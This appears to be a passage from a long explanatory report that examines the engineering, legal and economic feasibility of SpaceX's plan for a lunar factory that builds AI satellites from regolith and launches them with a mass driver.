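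Launching often enough would be difficult at first. Starship now flies every few months. Musk has promised weekly flights early in 2027 and two a week by the end of that year, according to Profeta. At two a week, launching the factory would take between eight months and more than two years, even if no flights went to AI satellites or NASA. In October 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses US launches, began taking comments on a proposal to allow up to 100 Starship launches a year from Texas and later up to 456, according to the FAA's *SpaceX Starship Super Heavy Project at the Boca Chica Launch Site*. SpaceX could easily deliver the factory with 456 launches a year. But its goal of launching 100 gigawatts of AI satellites from Earth would take 10,000 flights a year, which would require more than twenty such sites.

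### What Starship has done so far

On 22 May 2026, SpaceX flew a larger, redesigned Starship for the first time, carrying 20 mock satellites on the rocket's 12th test flight, according to PBS's *SpaceX launches its biggest Starship mega rocket yet on test flight* (2026). Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) reported that the FAA then required a mishap investigation before the next launch.

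On Starship's 13th flight, on 24 July, the ship released 20 Starlink satellites, according to Kovac's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* (2026). The flight was suborbital, so the satellites could not stay up. Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026) reports that the booster, Starship's first stage, hit the water on target but hard.

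Starship first reached orbit on its 14th flight, on 28 September, and released 26 V3 Starlink satellites there. SpaceX cut the flight short for safety, according to Scripps News' *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026), and the ship came down north of Hawaii after three hours.

The 15th flight lifted off on 13 November and deployed another 26 satellites. The ship stayed in orbit for most of a day, restarted an engine to leave orbit and flew back to Texas, where the launch tower caught it in its mechanical arms. It was the first time SpaceX had caught the upper stage, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too but diverted it to the Gulf of Mexico. Xinhua describes a splashdown offshore, while EconoTimes' *Starship Flight 15 Catches Ship as Super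 Heavy Explodes Before Splashdown* (2026) reports that the booster exploded first.

The catch matters for the Moon because tankers are affordable only if SpaceX can fly them repeatedly. But SpaceX has yet to recover both stages from one flight, and it has not shown how much repair a caught ship needs before flying again.

SpaceX has made much less progress on refuelling. A Starship has moved several tonnes of liquid oxygen between its own tanks, but as of late August no two Starships had docked and transferred propellant, according to Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026). Spacecraft have refuelled one another in orbit since 1978, but with small amounts of propellant that can be stored at ordinary temperatures. A lunar flight would require transferring hundreds of tonnes of very cold liquid. In weightlessness, the liquid drifts around the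 tank with bubbles of gas, so the joined ships would probably have to accelerate gently during pumping to keep the liquid over the outlet.

In early 2026, NASA and SpaceX planned to conduct the first ship-to-ship test later that year, according to Universe Today's *NASA Updates Artemis Program, Adding a Mission and Delaying Lunar Landing*. Profeta now gives early 2027 as the date for the test.

This makes the reported March 2027 date for Starship's first uncrewed Moon landing very unlikely. Within about three months, SpaceX would have to demonstrate refuelling, repeat it perhaps ten times and reach the Moon, with a rocket that has flown four times since May. jatan.space's *Moon Monday issue 276* criticised SpaceX and NASA for not giving a firm target for the landing. NASA needs the uncrewed landing to happen before its astronauts land in 2028, so late 2027 or 2028 seems more realistic.

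A successful first landing would still leave much to prove. NASA's contract requires the test lander to lift off again and fire its engines, but not to make the whole trip back. The lander will also be lighter because it will fly without life-support equipment, so it will need fewer tankers than a real mission. The flight will therefore not fully test how the depot is filled, according to *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*. A delivery of factory equipment would be heavier still.

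Landing upright is another concern. The lander is 52 meters tall, about the height of a 14-story building. Slopes near the lunar south pole reach 20 degrees, and NASA's safety limit for the lander's tilt is 8 degrees, according to Spaceflight Now. The inspector general warned that Starship might keep moving after touchdown and tip over. On a cargo flight, that could destroy the ship and 100 tonnes of machinery. Robots could level a landing pad, but the first few ships would have to land before any robots were there to build one.

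### Choosing a site

SpaceX has described the ship in some detail but has published no site, power system, crew size or layout for Moonbase Alpha. According to its website, the crewed lander will have a cabin of more than 600 cubic meters, which would let an early crew live in the ship. The company also says there that Starship will land NASA's astronauts near the south pole to survey "the likely area of a future Moon base". NASA chose that region, and SpaceX might well choose it too, mainly for the sunlight.

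A day on the Moon lasts 29.5 Earth days, so most of the surface gets about two weeks of daylight followed by two weeks of night. At night the ground cools below −150 °C and solar panels produce no power. A base that drew one megawatt, about as much as eight AI1 satellites, would use around 350 megawatt-hours each night. Good lithium batteries store about a quarter of a megawatt-hour per tonne, so the base would need about 1,400 tonnes of batteries. They would weigh more than the whole factory in the example above and require another 14 landings.

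At the poles, the Sun circles close to the horizon all year because the Moon's axis tilts by only about 1.5 degrees. A few high ridges and crater rims near the south pole are in sunlight for more than 80% of the year, and their dark spells last days instead of weeks. Solar panels there would have to stand upright and turn to follow the Sun, and in a large array they would shade one another. Well-lit ground is also scarce, which could limit a factory long before it limited a small research station. Some crater floors nearby never get sunlight and hold water ice, which a base could use for drinking water, oxygen and perhaps rocket propellant.

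A nuclear reactor would work anywhere on the Moon, day or night. Patrick Suermann, who teaches construction science at Texas A&M University, pointed out to Kovac that NASA plans one for its base. But early space reactors would supply tens or hundreds of kilowatts, which is enough for a small crew but far less than heavy industry uses.

### Dust, radiation and people

Lunar dust is sharp, because neither wind nor water has worn it smooth, and it clings to surfaces. During the Apollo missions it stuck to seals and clogged filters. At a factory it would also settle on solar panels and radiators and wear down bearings. Rocket exhaust can blast the dust into nearby equipment. The Apollo 12 crew landed about 160 meters from an older probe, Surveyor 3, and found that grains thrown up by their engine had scoured its surface. Starship is many times heavier than an Apollo lander, so SpaceX would probably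 need hard landing pads, banks of soil or a long distance between its landing site and its machines.

The Moon has no magnetic field or atmosphere to block radiation. China's Chang'e 4 lander measured about 1.4 millisieverts a day on the surface. At that rate, an unshielded worker would reach NASA's career limit of 600 millisieverts in a little over 14 months. Solar storms would add to that total and can deliver a dangerous dose within hours. Builders could prevent most of this exposure by burying living quarters under a few meters of regolith, but that would add heavy digging to the early work.

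Both hazards are reasons to use robots, which Musk wants to do anyway, and the Moon is close enough for people on Earth to steer them. A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to go there and back, which is awkward for delicate work but manageable for digging and hauling. The base would probably still need a small crew at first for unforeseen repairs. NASA could not rescue the crew in an emergency, according to NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*.

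### NASA's Moon Base and its $10 billion

NASA has a more detailed plan for its own base. *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes three phases. Until 2029, robots will search the south pole for good building sites. Between 2029 and 2032, NASA wants to set up power, cargo transport and communications. After 2032 it will make the outpost livable for longer stays, although Kovac's article says the base is due for completion by 2032.

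Astronauts are due to return to the Moon first, on Artemis IV, no earlier than 2028. Artemis III was to have made that landing, but in February 2026 NASA turned it into a test of docking with one or both landers in Earth orbit. The test is on track for mid-2027, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). NASA's safety panel still has concerns about the landing plan and said in October that it would recommend that the agency re-examine it, according to *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026).

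SpaceX may not be the company that lands NASA's astronauts on the Moon. NASA reopened the competition because Starship was late, and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, now proposes a route that avoids transferring propellant. Three New Glenn rockets would leave stages in orbit, and a fourth would launch the Blue Moon lander, which would dock with those stages and use them to leave for the Moon. This plan could well land astronauts sooner, but it is less suited to building a factory because Blue Moon would carry up to 22 tons of cargo, according to Scientific American, compared with Starship's 100.

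On 7 November 2026, NASA chose eight companies, including SpaceX, Blue Origin and Lockheed Martin, to compete for deliveries to the Moon worth up to $10 billion in total over the next decade. SpaceX has won only the right to bid. NASA will order deliveries one at a time, for scientific instruments, new technology and parts of its own base. At SpaceX's advertised price, the entire $10 billion would pay to land 100 tonnes, or one full Starship load. NASA will presumably get better prices, but the program is for moving an outpost's equipment in small lots, and Musk's plans are far larger.

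NASA announced other awards at the same time. Blue Origin, Impulse Space, and Arrow Science and Technology will share $1.3 billion for work that includes testing communications, finding ways to move cargo between Earth and the Moon, and surveying the surface with drones. SpaceX will launch satellites on a Starship in 2028 to test communications technology. Several companies, including Blue Origin's subsidiary Honeybee Robotics, will work on generating power and sending it wirelessly.

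This money pays for some of what a satellite factory would need first, but not for the factory itself. NASA wants a place for astronauts to live and do research, and it has not asked anyone to refine lunar metal into satellites or build a mass driver. The agency has committed nearly $7 billion to the SpaceX and Blue Origin landers and expects to spend more than $18 billion on them by 2030, according to NASA OIG. If SpaceX gets Starship to refuel in orbit and land on the Moon, public money will have paid for part of that work, and the company can then use the same ship for its own cargo. SpaceX would have to fund everything after that from its own business or its investors.

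### Who may occupy the ground and own the soil

SpaceX would also need a legal right to use the site. The basic law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds the United States, Russia, China and more than a hundred other countries. Under Article II, no country may appropriate the Moon by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation", or in any other way. The United States therefore cannot own land there or give SpaceX title to it.

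The treaty does allow private activity. Article VI makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorize and continually supervise their activities. US law has long been unclear about which agency would supervise a factory on the Moon. A presidential order of August 2025 told the Commerce Department to propose a process for authorizing new kinds of space activity. SpaceX would keep ownership of its machines under Article VIII. Article XII would require it to open the base to representatives of other countries on a reciprocal basis, after reasonable notice, which could be a problem for a company with manufacturing secrets.

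The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 gives US citizens, including companies, the right to own, use and sell space resources they have obtained, as long as they respect the country's international obligations. The act also states that the United States is not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. SpaceX would therefore own the regolith it dug up, but nobody would own the ground itself, and a competitor could lawfully start digging nearby.

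The Artemis Accords, principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, cover neighboring operations of this kind. About sixty countries have now joined, but Russia and China have not. The signatories agree that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They also provide for safety zones, which are areas around an operation where other activity could cause harmful interference. A country announces the zone, explains the hazard and coordinates with others who want to enter. The zone should be no larger than the hazard requires, and it should end when the operation does. The Accords are not legally binding, and a safety zone gives no right to keep others out.

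Lawyers disagree about whether all this permits mining on an industrial scale. Supporters compare the Moon to the high seas, where no country owns the water but a fishing crew owns its catch. They note that Article I of the treaty guarantees the free use of space, and that nobody objected when the United States and the Soviet Union kept the rocks they brought home. Opponents argue that a country cannot grant its companies property rights that it is forbidden to hold itself, and that collecting a few hundred kilograms of rock for science is a poor precedent for large-scale commercial mining. The comparison with fishing is also imperfect because fish move and breed, while a mine uses up the ground it stands on. Russia's space agency called a 2020 US order supporting lunar mining an attempt to expropriate outer space.

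The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and provides for an international system to govern mining once it becomes feasible. Fewer than twenty countries belong to it, and none of them launches its own astronauts, so it does little to restrain SpaceX.

SpaceX's ownership of the material it mines is probably more legally secure than its long-term use of one site, since US law explicitly allows such ownership and many governments accept the principle. A factory, its solar panels and its launcher would stand on the same ground for decades. If that ground were one of the few well-lit ridges near the south pole, the safety zone could in practice keep everyone else out, and other countries could reasonably call that appropriation by occupation. The treaty has no court to decide such a dispute, so the outcome would depend largely on what governments tolerated.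 A United Nations working group is trying to agree on principles for space resources, under a plan that runs to 2027.

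## Making satellites from lunar soil

SpaceX wants its lunar factory to refine regolith into metal, silicon and glass for AI satellites. Its prospectus describes the idea in a few sentences, in a list of growth strategies. The company expects lunar raw materials to provide most of each satellite's mass and plans to "ship chips and other lower mass elements from Earth". It does not say which parts it counts as lower-mass elements or what they would weigh. It lists "extracting and processing lunar resources at commercial scale" among the hurdles, and it discusses exporting lunar materials only as a later step, once such methods "are proven feasible".

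Musk wants robots to do much of the work. He told investors on 4 August that robots would "scale up manufacturing on the moon" until SpaceX could build the mass driver there (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*). He gave no details about the robots, but Wall presumes he is counting on Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing.

### What regolith contains

Regolith is mostly oxygen, silicon and common metals, joined together in minerals. China's Chang'e-6 probe brought back 1,935 grams of it from the far side of the Moon in June 2024. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Nature of the lunar far-side samples returned by the Chang'E-6 mission*, measured its composition as oxides, which convert to these elements:

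| Element | Share of Chang'e-6 soil by mass | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 42% | Rocket propellant, air |
| Silicon | 21% | Solar cells, glass |
| Iron | 13% | Factory machinery, brackets |
| Calcium | 8.5% | Wires that stay in a vacuum |
| Aluminum | 7.6% | Frames, radiators, wires |
| Magnesium | 4.3% | Light alloys |
| Titanium | 1.6% | Strong, heat-resistant parts |

The soil's metal content varies from place to place. Chang'e-5 landed on a lava plain on the near side, where the soil contains about 17% iron and 6% aluminum, based on the oxide figures in *Million-year solar wind irradiation recorded in chang'E-5 and chang'E-6 samples*. The bright highlands have the most aluminum, typically 10 to 18%, according to the review *Lunar Resources* (Crawford, 2014). The south pole, the most likely site for a base, also has aluminum-rich ground, which would suit a factory that makes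 frames and radiators. But no spacecraft has yet brought soil back from either pole, so SpaceX would have to test the ground before choosing a refinery design.

Billions of years of meteorite impacts have also made regolith easier to process by crushing it. Crawford gives an average grain size of about 60 micrometers, finer than most beach sand. But the regolith is loose only at the surface and is tightly packed by a depth of 30 centimeters.

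The Moon has very little hydrogen, carbon or nitrogen. Crawford reports averages of 46 parts per million of hydrogen, 124 of carbon and 81 of nitrogen in the soils that Apollo astronauts and Soviet probes collected. Nearly all of it arrived in the solar wind, the stream of particles from the Sun. Plastics, glues, circuit boards, rubber seals and most coolants require these elements, as do the carbon-fiber radiators that Forethought considered for AI satellites. To collect 100 kilograms of carbon, a factory would have to heat about 800 tonnes of soil to 700 °C or more. That would take roughly 145,000 kilowatt-hours, or six days of output from a one-megawatt power plant. Ice near the poles could supply hydrogen and perhaps some carbon, but nobody has measured how much is there or tried to mine it.

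### A satellite, part by part

SpaceX has not published a parts list, so the table below is an illustrative guess at how a two-tonne satellite like AI1 might divide up. In the cautious case, the factory makes only simple, heavy parts. In the ambitious case, it makes nearly everything except electronics and a few small components.

| Part | Mass (kg) | What regolith could supply | Cautious imports (kg) | Ambitious imports (kg) |
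|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame and booms | 250 | Aluminum, iron, titanium | 20 | 5 |
| Solar panels | 600 | Silicon, glass, aluminum | 30 | 5 |
| Radiators and pumps | 500 | Aluminum | 70 | 40 |
| Wiring | 100 | Aluminum, calcium | 10 | 5 |
| Chips, boards and power converters | 300 | Casings, cooling plates | 300 | 150 |
| Lasers, radios and sensors | 100 | Casings, simple glass | 80 | 35 |
| Thrusters and propellant | 100 | Tanks, perhaps oxygen | 100 | 10 |
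| Batteries | 50 | Casings | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 2,000 | | 660 | 260 |

Earth must still supply 33% of the satellite's mass in the cautious case and 13% in the ambitious one. Electronics account for much of that in both cases. A ground-based Nvidia rack as powerful as AI1 weighs about 1.4 tonnes, including its steel cabinet, so reaching even 300 kilograms would require SpaceX to strip it almost to bare circuit boards.

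An aluminum frame is the easiest part to make on the Moon. Aluminum also works for radiators, though it is heavier than carbon fiber for the same cooling. Copper is scarce in lunar soil, so the factory could make wires from aluminum or calcium instead. Calcium conducts well. It is impractical for wiring on Earth because it reacts with air almost immediately, but there is no air on the Moon or in deep space.

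Propellant is harder to make from lunar soil. Starlink satellites steer with thrusters that run on argon, and Crawford estimates that regolith contains no more than about one part per million of it. Extracting 100 kilograms would mean processing at least 100,000 tonnes of soil. Oxygen is a more plentiful alternative, but it corrodes hot thruster parts. The ambitious case assumes that a satellite in deep space needs little propellant, and that it needs only a small battery because no planet blocks its sunlight.

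### Separating metal from oxygen

A refinery has to break the strong chemical bonds between oxygen and the other elements in the soil. On Earth, smelters do this with coal, natural gas and a lot of water, all of which a lunar factory would have to import. Apart from equipment, molten regolith electrolysis needs only soil and electricity.

Marks (2026) explains the process in an interview with Vlada Stamenkovic, who leads Blue Origin's work on space resources. The reactor heats the soil to about 1,600 °C. Solid regolith barely conducts electricity, but molten regolith does, so two electrodes can pass a current through it. Positively charged metal and silicon ions move to one electrode, where they collect as liquid. Negatively charged oxygen ions move to the other, where they form gas bubbles that the reactor captures.

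The operator chooses which element to extract by adjusting the voltage. For each oxide:

minimum voltage = energy needed to split the oxide ÷ electric charge moved

At 1,600 °C, the minimum voltage is roughly 0.8 for iron oxide, 1.5 for silicon dioxide and 1.9 for aluminum oxide. Iron therefore comes out first, followed by silicon and then aluminum. Stamenkovic told Marks that his reactor can "tap them off one by one". What remains can become glass.

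The separation is probably less clean in practice, because some iron is still in the melt when silicon starts to come out, and magnesium oxide splits at about the same voltage as aluminum oxide. Many processes therefore produce alloys. *A Comprehensive Review of Lunar-based Manufacturing and Construction* (2024) summarizes a study by Guerrero-Gonzalez and Zabel that compared three plants for the lunar south pole. One made low-carbon steel using hydrogen and a carbon-based gas, another made aluminum-silicon alloys using molten salt and vacuum distillation, and the third made ferrosilicon by molten regolith electrolysis. The ferrosilicon plant was the most efficient, but ferrosilicon is a brittle mixture of iron and silicon that isn't used to build spacecraft. SpaceX would have to refine it further or accept a less efficient process.

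Several groups have shown that the chemistry works on simulated soil, which they make from Earth rocks to match the Apollo samples. *FarView* (2024), a proposal for a radio telescope on the far side with antennas of lunar aluminum, reports laboratory experiments that extracted aluminum, silicon, iron and oxygen. Its developers have also devised a two-step process for high-purity aluminum. But no one has yet smelted metal on the Moon, and all the long-running experiments have taken place in Earth's gravity. Bubbles rise more slowly in the Moon's gravity, which is a sixth as strong, and they block the current if they cling to an electrode. Blue Origin has studied this problem with computer simulations of different reactor and electrode shapes. Stamenkovic is confident in the results but said that regolith will definitely bring surprises.

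A lunar refinery's main operating need would be electricity. Stamenkovic puts the minimum for useful chemical processing at around a megawatt, because no design can reduce the energy needed to break a chemical bond. Early lunar power systems are far smaller. Blue Origin's Power Tower, a 20-meter-tall solar array for NASA's base, should supply a little more than 10 kilowatts, according to *Blue Origin unveils huge 'Power Tower' to boost solar electricity* (Dossett, 2026). A one-megawatt refinery would need about a hundred of these towers.

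Suppose a lunar satellite factory uses 100 kilowatt-hours for each kilogram of finished satellite, about seven times what an aluminum smelter on Earth uses per kilogram of metal. One megawatt of continuous power would then be enough to make 88 tonnes a year, or 44 two-tonne satellites. At SpaceX's target of 100 kilowatts per tonne, a gigawatt of AI satellites would weigh 10,000 tonnes, and producing that much each year would take about 114 megawatts running day and night.

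That is a lot of energy, but the factory would make solar panels that could supply it. At the same rate, making a two-tonne satellite takes 200,000 kilowatt-hours, which its panels could generate in 56 days of sunlight. A factory that could make good panels could therefore expand its power supply quickly. It would also need only a modest amount of digging. The aluminum for a gigawatt of satellites would require about 30,000 tonnes of highland soil if the refinery recovered all the metal, and a medium-sized quarry on Earth moves that much in a few weeks.

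### Solar cells from simulated soil

Blue Origin has done the most to show that a factory could make the solar panels. The company announced in *Blue Alchemist Technology Powers Our Lunar Future* (2023) that it had been making solar cells and aluminum wire from simulated regolith since 2021. Its reactor produces silicon, a second process purifies it to more than 99.999%, and a third deposits it in thin layers to make cells. The company also makes cover glass from what is left in the reactor. It says this glass should let the cells last more than ten years, instead of being ruined by radiation within days.

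In its announcement, the company did not give the cells' efficiency or the number it had made. At 10% efficiency, SpaceX's AI1 would need about 1,100 square meters of panels instead of 600, with longer booms and more wiring. Making a few working cells in a laboratory also provides little information about how to produce them by the square kilometer.

NASA has supported the work with $34.7 million. When Blue Origin won the award in 2023, it said the money would lead to an autonomous demonstration in simulated lunar conditions by 2026. Blue Alchemist passed a critical design review, NASA's check that a design is ready to build and test, in September 2025, and Blue Origin's *Blue Alchemist Hits Major Milestone Toward Permanent and Sustainable Lunar Infrastructure* repeated the 2026 date. Stamenkovic told Marks that in the test, regolith simulant will go into large vacuum chambers and a solar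 cell will come out, "and we won't have touched anything". By early December 2026, Blue Origin had not announced a result.

Purity is the hardest part of making a solar cell. Silicon that is 99.999% pure can still contain ten impurity atoms per million. Makers on Earth usually want at most one, and the limit for some metals is much stricter. Titanium can noticeably weaken a cell at less than one atom per billion, because it traps the electrons that sunlight sets free. Blue Origin says its grade of silicon is pure enough for efficient cells. That could be true if the remaining impurities are mostly harmless, but the company has not published a breakdown of them.

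Lunar soil is also a poor starting material. Producers on Earth start with quartz that is nearly pure silicon dioxide. They make crude silicon from it, convert that into a gas using hydrogen and chlorine, distill the gas and turn it back into a solid. A lunar factory would start with soil containing plenty of iron and titanium. To use the same process, it would have to import hydrogen and chlorine and recycle them with very little loss. It could instead melt the silicon and let it freeze slowly from one end. Most metal atoms stay in the liquid and collect in the last part to freeze, which the factory can cut off. This works badly for boron, which enters the solid almost as readily as it stays in the liquid. Blue Origin says its method uses only sunlight and silicon from the reactor, but it doesn't say exactly how the method works.

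Crawford notes that the Moon's hard vacuum could help with depositing thin layers and making very pure materials, which on Earth require expensive vacuum chambers. However, the vacuum would be worse near a busy factory, because the refinery would leak oxygen and the excavators would raise dust.

### Why the chips would come from Earth

Computer chips are far harder to make than solar cells. A solar cell is a large, simple device with one main junction, and it still works if parts are slightly flawed. A modern AI chip has more than 100 billion transistors with features a few nanometers across, and a speck of dust can ruin it. Its silicon has to be at least a thousand times purer than a solar cell's. Making it takes hundreds of steps, enormous amounts of ultrapure water, and dozens of materials that are rare or missing in regolith, including copper, tungsten, fluorine gases and light-sensitive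 plastics.

The equipment is an equally serious obstacle. The machines that print the finest patterns on chips each weigh more than 100 tonnes, more than Starship is supposed to land in one flight, and specialists keep them running around the clock. A lunar chip plant would also need a whole industry of suppliers.

Chips are also the part most worth shipping. Forethought prices a gigawatt of computing equipment at $25.6 billion. With two kilograms of electronics per kilowatt, the electronics would cost about $13,000 a kilogram. Landing them on the Moon would cost $700 to $2,300 a kilogram if Starship could reach Earth orbit for $100 a kilogram. SpaceX is therefore right to import the chips, but it is less clear whether everything else is worth making on the Moon.

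### Robots, and factories that copy themselves

Engineers have studied automated lunar factories since at least 1980, when a NASA team designed one that would build a copy of itself. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) describes a spacecraft delivering a 100-ton "seed" factory, which would use only lunar materials and established processing methods to grow into a complete system that can manufacture products and copy itself. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), NASA's summary of the work, calls for a factory that people on Earth could control and reprogram. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a version in which the seed unpacks itself into a circle and expands outward, because a circle keeps distances inside the factory short.

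In a second NASA-era example, the Telefactors Working Group imagined making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, enough to generate 500 gigawatts. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the group calculated that a 100-ton plant that could not copy itself would take 6,000 years. That is about 167 tons a year, or 1.7 times the plant's own weight. If each plant could build another every year, there would be 8,192 plants after 13 years, and together they could make the million tons in about nine months, so the whole job would take less than 14 years.

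The approach depends on closure, the NASA team's term for a factory's ability to make all the parts it needs to copy itself. A factory that can make 95% of its own mass would still have to import 495 tonnes to grow from 100 tonnes to 10,000. Those imports would be the parts that are hardest to make, such as chips, precision bearings, motors and sensors. The team assumed in 1980 that its seed factory would need only local materials, which is still optimistic today.

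*Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes a more gradual approach. Operators on Earth would start with crude machines that can make only some of their own parts, and later generations would become more capable until the industry needed no imports. In its simple model, landing as little as 12 tonnes over about 20 years could be enough. By the end, the equipment on the Moon would range from 156 tonnes, including 60 humanoid robots, to 40,000 tonnes, including 100,000 robots. The outcome seems to depend mostly on how fast the machines reproduce, which no experiment has measured.

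Robots have so far collected very little lunar soil by comparison. The largest load, just under two kilograms, was brought back by Chang'e-6. Li and colleagues report that about 1.6 kilograms of it came from eight scoops at a single spot, none deeper than three centimeters. ASCE's *Mining technologies dig up resources for life on the moon* (2026) describes PlanetVac, which flew on a Firefly Aerospace lander. It blows compressed gas at the ground and catches the dust that flies up, which takes seconds, while a mechanical scoop can take minutes or hours. But PlanetVac is designed for sampling rather than excavation, and a factory would have to replace the gas it uses.

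Routine production would probably be easier for robots than repairs, since robots already weld cars and handle silicon wafers on Earth with little help. In a factory with 10,000 parts that each last ten years on average, nearly three would fail every day, amid abrasive dust and large temperature swings. On Earth, technicians find the fault, improvise and order a spare. On the Moon, a robot would have to do all of that, or a person on Earth would have to guide it with a delay of a few seconds. Better AI would help with diagnosis and planning, but the robot would still need hands that survive the dust and a stock of spares. Musk has not said how many robots the factory would need or when he expects them to be ready.

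### How much could SpaceX afford to import?

The strongest physical argument for a lunar factory is the Moon's weak gravity. Crawford calculates that escaping from the Moon takes 22 times less energy than escaping from Earth. Patrick Suermann, the Texas A&M professor, told Kovac that a lunar factory would likely make economic sense because "the most expensive part of a launch is the fuel", but fuel is not the largest expense for today's rockets. Forethought's figures imply that the propellant for a Starship flight would cost about $900,000, or $9 per kilogram of payload, compared with a launch price of roughly $1,500 per kilogram. Even if the launch price fell to $100 per kilogram, propellant would account for less than a tenth of it. The Moon's weak gravity also helps only with mass that starts there, because anything brought from Earth has to escape Earth's gravity first and then land on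 the Moon.

Suppose that delivering a kilogram to the Moon costs r times as much as sending a kilogram from Earth directly to where the satellites will work. If s is the imported share, each kilogram of Moon-built satellite requires r × s in transport, while each kilogram of Earth-built satellite requires 1. The Moon comes out ahead only if:

s < 1/r

SpaceX must also deliver the factory. If the factory weighs F tonnes, including all its spare parts and any equipment for launching the satellites that comes from Earth, and it makes M tonnes of satellites before it wears out, the condition becomes:

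s + F/M < 1/r

These formulas include only transport costs. They treat a solar panel as costing no more to make on the Moon than in Texas, which favors lunar manufacturing.

If the alternative is a satellite in low Earth orbit, r is between 7 and 23, depending on how many tankers each landing needs. If the satellites have to work in deep space, one built on Earth needs extra propellant to get there. Its 150 kilowatts of solar power can run efficient electric thrusters, so about 36% more mass at launch would be enough, which reduces r to between 5 and 17.

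| Where the satellite works | Tankers per landing | r | Highest imported share, ignoring the factory | If the factory makes 100 times its own mass | If it makes 10 times its own mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | 6 | 7 | 14% | 13% | 4% |
| Low Earth orbit | 22 | 23 | 4% | 3% | Cannot break even |
| Deep space | 6 | 5 | 19% | 18% | 9% |
| Deep space | 22 | 17 | 6% | 5% | Cannot break even |

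The cautious satellite, at 33%, doesn't break even in any case. The ambitious one, at 13%, breaks even only with Musk's lowest tanker count and a very productive factory. To make 100 times its mass in ten years, a 1,000-tonne factory would have to produce 10,000 tonnes of satellites a year. The plant in the Telefactors example would make only about 17 times its mass in ten years. Its F/M is therefore 6%, which lowers the limit from 14% to about 8%.

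A factory that copied itself could reduce F/M almost to zero, because most of its later growth would come from lunar material. But it would not change 1/r, so the satellite's own imports would still have to meet that limit, and most of them are electronics that the factory cannot make.

SpaceX could not get around the limit by building heavier satellites, because the imports should be compared with the mass of an Earth-built satellite that has the same computing power. If a four-tonne satellite built on the Moon did the same work as a two-tonne one from Earth, its 260 kilograms of imports would be only 6.5% of its mass, but SpaceX would have saved nothing by making it heavier. The extra weight would be acceptable, though, if lunar metal and launches from the Moon were cheap. SpaceX could then use thick aluminum radiators and inefficient solar cells with little effect on the calculation.

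Cheaper landings would help more than anything else. Liquid oxygen makes up nearly four-fifths of Starship's propellant, and the refinery would produce oxygen as a by-product. Blue Origin says that refueling with lunar oxygen could eventually make landings up to 60% cheaper, but it does not show the calculation, and its landers work differently from Starship. If SpaceX saved as much, an r of 7 would fall to 2.8 and the limit would rise to 36%, enough for even the cautious satellite before counting the factory. An r of 23 would fall to about 9, and the limit would be 11%. SpaceX might therefore do better to sell or use lunar oxygen first and make satellites later.

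Cheap launches from Earth would make the lunar factory affordable, but they would also remove most of the financial reason to build it. At $100 per kilogram and 100 kilowatts per tonne, launching a gigawatt of Earth-built satellites would cost about $1 billion, compared with $25.6 billion for the computing equipment inside. Eliminating the launch cost would therefore save less than 4% of the combined bill. At today's $1,500 per kilogram, the saving would be much larger, but so would the cost of delivering the factory.

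Musk's better argument is that if rocket capacity from Earth is limited, a lunar factory could in principle produce more satellites per flight. Again ignoring the factory, the number of satellites per flight rises by a factor of 1/(r × s), where s is the imported share. With an r of 7 and an imported share of 13%, each flight yields only about 10% more satellites than if it carried finished ones from Earth. A tenfold gain would require an imported share of 1.4%, or 29 kilograms for a two-tonne satellite. Even in the ambitious case, the chips, circuit boards and power converters alone weigh 150 kilograms.

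## The electromagnetic launcher

SpaceX could launch Moon-built satellites on rockets, but importing the fuel would cancel out the benefit of building them there. Bringing a one-tonne satellite to the Moon's escape speed with Starship's engines would take about 0.9 tonnes of propellant, even if the rocket weighed nothing. The refinery could supply the oxygen, but the rest is methane, and the Moon has so little carbon that SpaceX would probably have to bring about 200 kilograms of methane from Earth for every tonne of satellite. That is 20% of the satellite's mass, which exceeds the 19% limit on all imports, including chips, in the most favorable case. A mass driver would need only electricity, which the factory's own solar panels could generate.

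The Moon is also a much better place for a mass driver than Earth. Its escape speed is about 2.4 kilometers per second, compared with 11.2 on Earth, so a track there can be about 22 times shorter for the same acceleration. The Moon also has no air, whereas a satellite leaving a track on Earth's surface at escape speed would hit the densest part of the atmosphere at more than 30 times the speed of sound.

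### How the coils throw a payload

The payload rides in a carrier, which early designers called a bucket. Current running through coils of wire in the carrier makes it an electromagnet. The carrier travels along a row of drive coils fixed to the ground. Sensors track its position so that each drive coil switches on just before the carrier arrives and pulls it forward. As the carrier passes, the current in the drive coil reverses and pushes it away, while the next coil is already pulling it.

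The force between a drive coil and a carrier coil is:

force = I₁ × I₂ × dM/dx

I₁ and I₂ are the currents in the two coils. dM/dx, the gradient of their mutual inductance, measures how sharply the magnetic link between them changes as the carrier moves. Snow and Kolm explain in *Electromagnetic Launch of Lunar Material* that this force is large only while the coils are close together, so the timing has to be exact. In *Mass Drivers I*, Arnold, Bowen and colleagues describe a design from a 1977 NASA summer study that switches on each coil when the carrier's coil is a little over a third of a coil diameter away.

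The carrier levitates at speed. Its magnets induce currents in a metal guideway around it, and those currents push it back toward the center whenever it drifts. At launch speed the carrier releases the payload, which coasts away. More coils then brake the carrier, recovering some of its energy, and it returns to the start for another load.

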